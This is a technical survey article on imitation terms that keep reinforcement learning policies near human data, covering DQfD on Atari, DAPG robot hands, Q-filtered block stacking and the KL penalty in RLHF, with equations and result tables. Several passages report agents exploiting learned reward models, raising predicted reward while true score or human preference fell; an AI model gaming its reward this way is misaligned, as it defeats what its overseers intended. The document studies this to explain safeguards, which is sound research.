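# Imitation terms that keep a reinforcement learning policy near human data, from DQfD, AlphaStar, TD3+BC and AWAC to RLHF

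## What an imitation term is and why a learner would need one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. An imitation term adds to that objective by giving the program credit for staying close to existing behavior, usually recordings of people doing the task or a model trained on such recordings. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers added imitation terms to many neural-network systems, including DQfD, which learned Atari games; a simulated robot hand; a block-stacking robot arm; AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II; agents for Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy; and TD3+BC and AWAC, two methods for learning from logged data. Developers use terms of the same form when they train language models from human feedback.

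### States, actions, rewards and critics

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a drone that provides wireless coverage to people on the ground. It is hovering over a dense crowd, and its battery is low. If it stays, it earns a high reward now but may soon lose power and fail its mission. If it flies off to recharge, it earns less now but more later. The drone's situation is the *state*, staying and recharging are the available *actions*, and the number it receives after each action is the *reward*. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

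Suppose staying earns 5 units of reward before the battery dies, while recharging earns nothing at first but 20 units by the end of the day. A *critic*, or Q-function, is a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. If the policy stays with probability 0.8 and recharges with probability 0.2, its average in this state is 8 units. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) defines the *advantage* of an action as its Q-value minus that average. Recharging has an advantage of +12 and staying has one of −3, so a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward recharging. In a real system the critic is a neural network fitted to experience, and its estimates can be badly wrong.

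### Learning by copying, and why the errors compound

*Behavior cloning* uses no reward. The learner receives recorded states and the actions an expert took in them, and it adjusts its policy to make those actions as probable as possible by maximizing the sum of log π(a|s) over the dataset. This is ordinary supervised learning. Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that standard language model pretraining, which predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) of existing text, also counts as behavior cloning, with the text as the demonstration.

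A cloned policy trains on the states that the expert visited but has to act in the states that its own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, and the task lasts T steps. At any given step, the chance of a first error is at most ε. After that error, the policy may face a state unlike anything in the demonstrations, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Summing over all steps gives as many as T²ε mistakes, compared with Tε if errors did not lead to further errors. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the worst-case bound is 10 mistakes, against an expected 0.1 without compounding.

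Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. The error then grows roughly linearly in T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. But DAgger needs an expert available during training, so it can't be used when the only human data is an archive of old games or a log of robot movements.

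How badly errors compound depends on the setting, and theoretical results since 2024 include cases both better and worse than quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the reward lost by imitating a deterministic expert can grow at most linearly with the length of the task. Their result requires the logarithmic loss described above, a single policy shared across time steps, and a class of policies that contains the expert's. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with reward rescaled for length, longer tasks did not make the clone worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's motor forces, a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert can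 suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a physical system that damps small disturbances by itself. They note that for discrete choices, such as words, the growth is at most polynomial.

So the compounding argument is weaker for text than for motor control. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on language models that operate websites, still uses it because such an agent acts on its own earlier outputs and on the pages its clicks have opened.

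Cloning has a second limit, which better theory cannot remove. Even a perfect copy is only as good as the original. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that a model trained to maximize the probability of human writing has to put probability on the bad writing too, and that its training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym. A reward can penalize the invented fact more heavily than the synonym.

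### The common objective

An imitation term lets the two signals work together. Nearly all the methods fit one template:

maximize: expected reward − w · distance(policy, anchor)

The *anchor policy* is the policy that training keeps the learned policy close to. It can be a cloned model, an earlier version of the learned policy, or the unknown mixture of people and programs that produced a dataset. The *imitation weight* w sets how much closeness to the anchor counts relative to reward. At w = 0 the template reduces to plain reinforcement learning, and as w grows the best policy approaches the anchor.

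The most common measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions and depends on the order in which one takes them. Write π for the policy in training and μ for the anchor. In a given state,

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ]

forward KL: KL(μ ‖ π) = Σₐ μ(a|s) · log [ μ(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

Both KL divergences are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Reverse KL averages over the actions that the trained policy takes, and forward KL averages over the actions of the anchor or the dataset. If the drone's anchor stays with probability 0.8 and the trained policy stays with probability 0.5, reverse KL is 0.22 and forward KL is 0.19 (with natural logarithms). The difference is small here, but the two directions penalize different kinds of departure from the anchor.

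Behavior cloning maximizes the log-probability of recorded actions, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the expert to the learner. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the value lost through cloning is at most proportional to the square root of this KL, multiplied by the square of the task's effective length.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reverse direction of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good answers written by people. This produces the *SFT model* (for supervised fine-tuning), which is a behavior clone. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a *reward model* on their choices. The reward model gives each answer a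 score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. In the last stage, policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high scores while a KL penalty keeps it near the SFT model. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, although each token can also be treated as a separate action.

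Papers that share this template can look as if they disagree, because they attach the coefficient to different terms. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their policy on a modified reward for each answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ]

Since the answers come from the trained policy, the logarithm averages out to reverse KL. The coefficient sits on the penalty, so β is the imitation weight and a larger β means more imitation. (Liu and colleagues write τ for the same quantity.) Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced TD3+BC, put the coefficient on the critic instead. Their policy outputs a single action π(s), and training maximizes the average over the dataset of

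λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action in the log. A larger λ here means *less* imitation. Dividing the expression by λ brings it into the common form and shows that the imitation weight is 1/λ. A reader who carries the intuition "turn the coefficient up to stay safer" from RLHF to TD3+BC will get the opposite of the intended effect.

For the reverse KL version, the best possible policy has an exact formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it as the anchor's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the drone, with the totals of 5 and 20 as rewards and an anchor that recharges 20% of the time, β = 50 raises recharging only to about 25%. At β = 15 it reaches 40%, and at β = 5 it reaches 83%. The formula uses only the ratio of reward to weight, so if every reward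 is multiplied by ten, the same β holds the policy back far less. This is one reason why a value of β from one paper is a poor guide to the right value in another.

### Four jobs for the same term

The template leaves open why anyone would want the policy near the anchor. Researchers have had at least four reasons.

One reason to use an imitation term is to help the learner find any reward at all. Some tasks give no reward until a long series of actions has gone right. If a task requires twenty correct choices in a row with four options each time, a policy that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, and before its first success it can't learn from the reward which choices were good. Imitating demonstrations starts the search near successful behavior. Fujimoto and Gu describe earlier combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning as ways to overcome exploration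 problems or speed up learning. Once the policy reaches the reward reliably, the term is no longer needed for this purpose and can in principle be removed.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot act in the world during training. Suppose the drone's logs contain only staying and recharging, but the critic, which produces a number for any action, assigns 40 units to landing on a nearby roof. An online learner would try the roof, earn little, and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot check it. Training also searches for the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to select the critic's largest overestimates. Fujimoto and Gu call errors on actions outside the dataset *extrapolation error*. An imitation term limits the damage by keeping the policy near actions for which the critic had data, and it is needed for as long as the learner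 has only the dataset.

Sometimes human-like behavior is part of the goal, but the reward does not measure it. A reward for winning a game, for example, does not measure whether the agent plays as people do. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. They asked people to judge the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they described the term as an important part of the task definition. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has to cooperate with human players, because it cannot discover their conventions by playing against copies of itself. More training does not make the imitation term redundant in such cases, because the term carries information that the reward lacks.

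The remaining purpose of an imitation term is to keep the policy where a learned reward is reliable. A reward model is trained on human judgments of a limited range of outputs, and outside that range its scores may mean little. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is direct evidence that the penalty helped prevent harmful over-optimization, at least with the small reward models of 2020.

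Extrapolation error and an unreliable reward model both cause trouble because the policy maximizes a network's estimate and ends up choosing actions or outputs for which the estimate is wrong. RLHF developers can send the policy's new outputs to human labelers and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their runs, but offline reinforcement learning rules out new data by definition. Stiennon and colleagues also credited the KL term with keeping the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer.

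These systems use imitation terms for different purposes. DQfD and the robotics systems mainly needed help finding reward, while TD3+BC and AWAC needed to limit extrapolation error. The Diplomacy agents had to play in a way that suited human partners, and AlphaStar used human games both to explore and to keep to human strategies. RLHF needs the term because its reward model is reliable only near its training data. A design that works for one purpose can fail for another. For example, fading the term to zero makes sense once a robot has learned to reach its reward, but in RLHF it removes the protection just as the policy becomes good at exploiting the reward model.

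## DQfD on Atari, first with game scores and then with rewards learned from people

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a Google DeepMind algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the game score and a small number of recorded human games. Its designers had systems such as data centers and autonomous vehicles in mind. Operators of such systems often have logs of an earlier controller but no accurate simulator, so an agent must learn on the real system, where performing badly for the first few million steps does damage. DQfD was meant to act sensibly from its first move and keep improving afterwards.

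### How DQfD trains

DQfD builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier Atari agent with no separate policy network. DQN's critic takes in the last four screen images and outputs a value for each of 18 joystick actions. The agent plays the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random move. It stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and trains the critic on samples from it. The critic's target for an action is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Since the agent chooses actions using the critic's values, an imitation term has to work by changing those values.

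Filling the buffer with human games is not enough, because it leaves the Q-network open to extrapolation error. A recording contains only one action per state, so nothing in the data corrects the network's values for the other 17 actions. The training target uses the highest value in the next state, so it passes any overestimate back to earlier states.

DQfD therefore minimizes a sum of four losses:

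J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ · J_n(Q) + λ₂ · J_E(Q) + λ₃ · J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the squared error against the target just described, with one refinement: the current network picks the next action and an older copy of the network evaluates it, which reduces overestimation. J_n is the same kind of error, but it adds up ten real rewards before turning to an estimate, so a late reward reaches earlier moves sooner. J_L2 penalizes large network weights to limit overfitting. The imitation term is J_E, the *large-margin loss*:

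J_E(Q) = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero when the critic values the demonstrator's action at least 0.8 above every other action. If the critic gives the demonstrator's action 3.0 and the best alternative 2.5, the loss is 2.5 + 0.8 − 3.0 = 0.3, even though the agent would already choose the demonstrator's action. Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1.0 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

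For the first 750,000 updates, DQfD trains only on the demonstrations. Then it starts playing and adds its own transitions to the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to demonstration data, since the agent's own transitions have no expert action to compare with.

*Prioritized replay* sets how often each transition is sampled. A transition's priority is the size of the critic's last error on it plus a constant, which is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own play. The probability of sampling a transition is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.4. A demonstration is therefore about 16 times as likely to be sampled as a transition from the agent's own play when the critic's last error on each was zero. The share of demonstrations in training adjusts automatically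 as the errors change. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it rose over time, and in most others it settled at a nearly constant level.

DQfD only loosely fits the common template of a reward term plus a closeness term. It keeps the policy close to a set of recorded demonstrations and measures closeness by gaps between action values, whereas RLHF uses a KL divergence. The imitation weight λ₂ is fixed, but the actual strength of imitation depends on how many demonstrations each batch contains. The imitation term also acts directly only in states that the human visited.

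### The 42-game study

Hester and colleagues picked 42 Atari games at random and had a human play each one three to twelve times. The recordings ranged from 5,574 to 75,472 transitions, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play. The researchers compared DQfD with a strong version of DQN trained without demonstrations and with pure behavior cloning.

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the DQN baseline in 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Cloning alone scored lower than the demonstrator in every game. DQfD also started with a higher score than the clone in 31 games, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the value losses helping it generalize from the recordings.

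The long-run picture is more mixed. By the per-game scores that Hester and colleagues list, the baseline's best stretch of training beat DQfD's in 22 of the 42 games, though often by very little. A few games show the range:

| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Baseline without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
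| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,930 | 2,200 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

Demonstrations made the largest difference where random play rarely finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline learned essentially nothing. DQfD did learn, but scored only about a seventh as much as the human did in their worst game. In Private Eye, it did no better than the clone, which scored 43,048.

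The ablations covered two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the initial score nearly as much. Hester and colleagues also ran three earlier methods on the same recordings. Two put demonstrations in the replay buffer without any imitation loss and did far worse than DQfD. The third, ADET, replaced the margin loss with a cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for behavior cloning) and came closer to DQfD's performance. But DQfD had set record scores in both games, so the ablations provide little evidence about games where demonstrations are a handicap.

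Road Runner is a useful case because reinforcement learning agents usually score there in a way that looks nothing like human play. It also had the smallest set of demonstrations, the best of which scored 20,200. DQfD outscored the baseline for the first 36 million steps and matched it afterwards, and both ended above 50,000. The margin loss sped up early learning without limiting the agent to human scores.

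### What the margin loss can cost

The margin loss treats every demonstrated action as correct. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator's action is worth 2.0 and another action is worth 2.4. The agent has tried both, so a squared error pulls each value toward its true figure. Write q_E for the critic's value of the demonstrator's action, q_B for its value of the better one, and λ for the supervised weight. Training then minimizes

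(q_E − 2.0)² + (q_B − 2.4)² + λ · max(0, q_B + 0.8 − q_E)

Until the margin is fully met, the minimum is at q_E = 2.0 + λ/2 and q_B = 2.4 − λ/2. The better action's value is higher by 0.4 − λ, so the greedy policy picks the worse action at any weight above 0.4. At DQfD's weight of 1.0, the values are 2.5 and 1.9. Training for longer on the same mixture of data doesn't help, because these wrong values are the exact solution. Once λ reaches 1.2, the margin is fully met and the values stay at 2.6 and 1.8.

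At a weight of 1.0, the same arithmetic makes the agent prefer the demonstrator's action to a better one whenever the true difference in value is below 1.0. DQfD trains on a compressed reward, log(1 + points), for positive scores. If the demonstrator's action earns no points immediately, an action that earns one point is worth about 0.69 more, all else being equal, and one that earns ten is worth about 2.4 more. In this simplified setting, the agent would therefore choose the demonstrator's action over the one-point action, but not over the ten-point action.

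In a real run, the balance also depends on what the agent samples. With ten value updates on each action for every imitation update, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.4 to 4.0, and a weight of 1.0 would do no harm. However, the agent has to try the better action to get those updates. If its greedy choice is the demonstrator's action, it takes other actions only through random moves. These make up 1% of its steps and are spread over 18 actions, so it would try any particular alternative about once in 1,800 visits.

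Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, who taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, objected that DQfD's loss "can make improving upon the demonstrator policy impossible". The example shows how this could happen in a single state. As a general rule it is too strong, since Hester and colleagues report that DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. (Their own score list supports 13. In Amidar, DQfD averaged 2,325 against the human's 2,341.)

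Those games don't show that the margin loss did no harm, though. In all of the 13 except Hero and James Bond, the baseline without demonstrations also beat the best human game, so plain reinforcement learning could outplay this demonstrator. In Video Pinball, the baseline scored three times the human's best, while DQfD scored below the human's best. Nair and colleagues' objection predicts this pattern, but DQfD differs from the baseline in several other ways, so the scores alone don't show that the margin loss caused the shortfall.

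A toy experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) built a grid world with two routes to a goal and supplied demonstrations of the longer one. After practicing in the grid, DQfD still took the long route. Their own algorithm, which learns from the rewards in the demonstrations and has no imitation loss, switched to the short one. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, so the two routes differed in value by less than 1. Based on the worked example, a weight of 1.0 should cause trouble in that range. In a driving game with recordings from three non-expert humans, DQfD led at first and then fell behind.

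DeepMind's follow-up, *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), relied much less on copying. It used the same 42 games but skipped pre-training, kept demonstrations at a fixed 25% of each batch, and applied the margin loss only to the best human episode in each game. Its strongest agent beat the best demonstration in 34 games, compared with 13 for DQfD by their count. That agent also had 128 copies playing in parallel, a larger network and a longer planning horizon, so the improvement can't be attributed to weaker imitation alone. In a more informative ablation on six games, removing the margin loss had no significant effect, while removing the demonstrations altogether severely damaged scores in games with rare rewards. The critic learns where reward can be found from recordings in the replay buffer, and in this system that seems to have been most of their value. The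 margin loss probably mattered less than in DQfD's ablation because, as Pohlen and colleagues suggest, it covered only one episode per game.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, compared two ways to learn from a simple rule-based controller that demonstrated how to escape from behind slow traffic. One was a margin loss that switched off wherever the critic gave another action a higher value than the demonstrated one. The other added a bonus of 2 to the reward for each demonstrated action, and it gave better success rates, rewards, speeds and distances in their simulation.

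Pre-training on demonstrations without any margin loss is also risky. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) pre-trained a DQN agent this way in a small key-and-door world. Their demonstrations came from a program written by a language model, in which they had replaced one or two skills with random moves. The agent's returns started high because it reproduced the demonstrated actions, but collapsed to near zero between 500,000 and one million steps, as online updates erased the copied behavior before the agent had learned a replacement. With one damaged skill, returns had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 after two million steps. Kadkol and Wong avoided the collapse by using the demonstrations only to estimate how promising each state was, and by giving every action in a state the same starting value. In most of the variants with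 one damaged skill, the agent then reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. So when demonstrations are flawed, it may be better not to copy their actions.

### Replacing the score with human preferences

All of these experiments gave the agent the reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI hid the game score from the agent and ran DQfD on a reward model instead. Their method has the same ingredients as RLHF, including an imitation term that stays on during reinforcement learning.

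They started from the same human recordings as Hester and colleagues. The agent first trained on these alone and then played. An annotator looked at 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip 1.7 seconds long, and marked the better one in each pair. The reward model learned to predict these choices from

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

where R₁ and R₂ are the model's total rewards for the two clips. After a second round of pre-training, this time with rewards from the model, the agent played 50 million steps in 500 rounds. New comparisons kept arriving and the reward model kept training on them, up to a total of 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score. In others it was a human contractor.

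The margin loss had a margin of 1 and a weight of 1. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural scale, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled its outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05, which made the margin 20 times the standard deviation of a single reward. This comparison is rough because values sum many rewards, but it suggests that imitation strongly influenced the policy in these runs.

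The nine games were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which the team added because they are hard to explore. Preferences and demonstrations together beat cloning in every game except Private Eye. Adding demonstrations to preferences brought large gains in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent that moves at random in those games rarely does anything worth comparing, so the annotator has little to teach it. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically one playthrough, improved performance significantly.

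In most of the other games, demonstrations made no clear difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance. The human had played Enduro poorly, and every trained agent beat the human's score. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the margin loss, the imitation term, during training. As it faded, Enduro scores rose, but scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the demonstrator to find reward.

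The team also trained the reward model on demonstrations, automatically labeling human clips as better than clips from the agent's early play. This raised scores in the three games that are hard to explore. It lowered the score in Breakout because the human never tunneled behind the wall, which is a strong tactic. The learned reward, like the imitation term, can therefore bias the agent toward the demonstrator.

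Human annotators mostly did about as well as the program, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, although the real game score does not, and the agent became passive. Mislabeled clips also contributed to the poor result.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Scores did not improve significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they were much worse than with a reward model that kept learning. The predicted reward rose while the true score plummeted, because the agent had found behavior that earned too much predicted reward. In the original runs, an annotator could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common, and the team saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models. The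 summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues failed in a similar way.

Ibarz and colleagues describe no change to the agent in these runs, so the margin loss was presumably still active, but it did not prevent the exploitation. This may be because the loss compares actions only in states from the recordings, so it does not directly penalize anything the agent does on a screen the human never saw. RLHF's reverse KL penalty is computed on the policy's own outputs, so it still applies when the policy reaches states that the demonstrations do not cover.

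## Robot hands and block stacking: imitation terms that fade or switch themselves off

DQfD's margin loss kept the same weight throughout training, so it could go on favoring the demonstrator's actions after the agent had found better ones. Two robotics papers from 2017 tried to get help from demonstrations early in training without limiting the final policy. DAPG, which trained a simulated robot hand, shrinks its imitation term on a fixed schedule. Nair and colleagues' block-stacking method uses the critic to decide, state by state, whether to imitate.

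### DAPG: a weight that fades

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints to carry a ball to a target, drive in a nail with a hammer, unlatch and open a door, and turn a pen to a given orientation. They used 25 successful demonstrations of each task. For the first three tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove gave the demonstrations in virtual reality. The pen was too hard to handle without a sense of touch, so its demonstrations came from a policy that had already learned the task through long reinforcement learning on a hand-designed reward.

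DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient) starts by training a policy to clone the demonstrations. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, for example, the policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but the policy could use that information only after it had learned to grasp the hammer properly. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore kept an imitation term during reinforcement learning.

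A policy gradient method tries out the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more probable. DAPG adds a second sum, taken over the demonstrations:

g = Σ (policy's own data) ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ (demonstrations) ∇ log π(a|s) · w

The second sum is the gradient of behavior cloning, multiplied by a weight w. At iteration k,

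w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions the policy has just tried, λ₀ is 0.1 and λ₁ is 0.95. Ideally, each demonstrated action would count in proportion to its own advantage, but estimating that would take extra trials or further assumptions. The formula instead begins by treating every demonstrated action as if it had a tenth of the advantage of the best action in the current batch.

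The factor λ₁ᵏ then halves about every 13.5 iterations. It had fallen to 7% of its starting value by iteration 52, when the ball-carrying policy reached 90% success, and would be at 0.6% by iteration 100. Rajeswaran and colleagues reasoned that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's at first, but would bias the gradient once the policy has caught up. They found that results depended little on the exact constants. This may be partly because the weight scales with the advantages, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the balance between the two sums, whereas it would with a fixed β in RLHF.

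The table compares DAPG with the same policy gradient algorithm trained without demonstrations. Times are hours of simulated robot experience needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | DAPG, reward only for success | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 5.8 | 98 | 17-fold |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | 8-fold |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | 3.5-fold |
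| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 29-fold |

Rajeswaran and colleagues report a saving of up to 30-fold and attribute it to the ball task, but their listed times support that figure only for the pen task. The 3.3 hours listed for the pen also exclude the time spent training the policy that supplied the demonstrations. With human demonstrations, the largest saving was 17-fold. However, the algorithm without demonstrations was given a reward full of hints about how to do the task. When rewarded only for success, it never learned three of the four tasks and took 322 hours to learn the pen task.

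DAPG's policies also moved more like a person and were more robust. After training on a single ball, the DAPG policy could handle balls of other sizes and masses that the policy trained on the hand-designed reward could not. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of human strategies. When they varied the ball during training, DAPG still learned and became more robust, while reinforcement learning from scratch did not learn in a comparable time.

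*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested DAPG on a physical three-fingered hand, using 20 demonstrations per task recorded by moving its fingers manually. DAPG cut the time to learn to turn a valve from 7.4 hours to 3.0, and the time to learn to flip a box from 4.1 to 1.5. These savings are much smaller than the simulated ones. The robustness result held only in part, since DAPG tolerated changes in the valve's starting position better than learning from scratch did, but noise in the robot's observations and actions less well.

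None of these comparisons separates the fading term from the cloning before it, so they don't show how much the fading term contributed. The schedule also doesn't depend on the robot's progress, so a robot that learns slowly loses its guidance as fast as one that learns quickly. The weight is the same for good and bad demonstrated actions.

### Nair and colleagues: a loss that the critic can switch off

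Nair and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a gripper, using 100 demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality. Their base algorithm, DDPG, trains a critic network and a policy network (the *actor*), which outputs one action and learns to raise the critic's value for it. They combined DDPG with *hindsight experience replay*, which stores each attempt a second time as if the result had been the goal, so the robot can learn how to reach some position even from a failed attempt.

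Each update uses 1,024 transitions from the robot's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations. On the demonstrations, the actor also has to minimize a behavior cloning loss:

L_BC = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The actor follows the gradient of λ₁ · J − λ₂ · L_BC, where J is the average value that the critic gives to the actor's actions. Nair and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 1/128. Since L_BC is a sum over 128 examples, the average squared distance has a weight of 1 and the average value has a weight of 0.001.

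They warned that this loss on its own prevents the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations, because it always pulls the actor back to them. Their weights can keep the actor very close to the demonstrations. Suppose that a motor command runs from −1 to 1 and that, in a single state, the critic's value rises by 10 for each unit the command moves away from the demonstrated one. If δ is the distance from the demonstrated command, the actor settles where the two gradients balance, at 0.001 × 10 = 2δ. This gives δ = 0.005, and more training does not change it.

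The *Q-filter* is their remedy. It multiplies each term of the loss by an indicator, which is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

L_BC = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

The actor now imitates a demonstrated action only if the critic rates it above the actor's own. In the example, the critic rates the actor's slightly larger command higher, so the imitation loss disappears for that state and the actor can move further. This method needs no schedule, and imitation can end in one state while continuing in another.

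On three simpler tasks, the robot received a reward only when the object was within 5 cm of its goal. The method learned block pushing about four times as fast as hindsight replay without demonstrations, and puck sliding about twice as fast, even though only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded. It also learned to pick up a block and hold it at a target in the air, which hindsight replay alone never did because random movements almost never grasp a block.

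In the stacking tasks, the first block was already in place. The "all-or-nothing" reward came only when the whole tower was complete, and the "per-block" reward rose with each correctly placed block. In the variant with resets, some training episodes started from the middle of a demonstration.

| Tower and reward | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation with resets | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
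|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, all-or-nothing | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, all-or-nothing | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, all-or-nothing | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, per-block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, per-block | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, per-block | 4% | 32% | – | – |

These are medians of each run's best success rate, and the results for tall towers rest on only two runs per method for four and five blocks and one for six. The last column shows that a good starting policy was not enough, because the critic was untrained when reinforcement learning began and its poor value estimates destroyed the cloned policy within the first epoch.

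Removing the cloning loss roughly halved learning speed with three blocks and prevented any success on taller towers. With four blocks, the robot placed one more and then stopped, since continuing risked knocking over what it had built. Removing only the filter had a weaker effect. It slowed learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers, where Nair and colleagues suggest that the more informative reward made demonstrations matter less. They had also thrown out more than half of the stacking recordings because the tower fell when they released a block, so the filter had fewer bad examples to catch.

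### What happens when the critic is wrong

The filter depends on the critic most at the start of training, when the critic's estimates are least accurate. Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, explained why this biases the filter against imitation. The actor soon finds actions that the critic overrates, and these score higher than the demonstrator's. A robot also acts many times per second, so a single action changes little and the two values being compared are nearly equal. Small errors in the critic can then determine which value is higher.

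Bøhn and colleagues measured how often the filter selected imitation on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place, with hand-written controllers as demonstrators. The rate started low and settled at roughly 30% to 50% of actions on all three tasks. It was similar for the pick-and-place controller, which never failed, and the sliding controller, which reached only 21% of its goals. They wanted heavy imitation at first and less later, and got closer to this by rating the controller's actions with a separate, fixed critic trained on the controller's own data. With this change, final performance stayed the same on pushing and sliding and improved considerably on pick-and-place.

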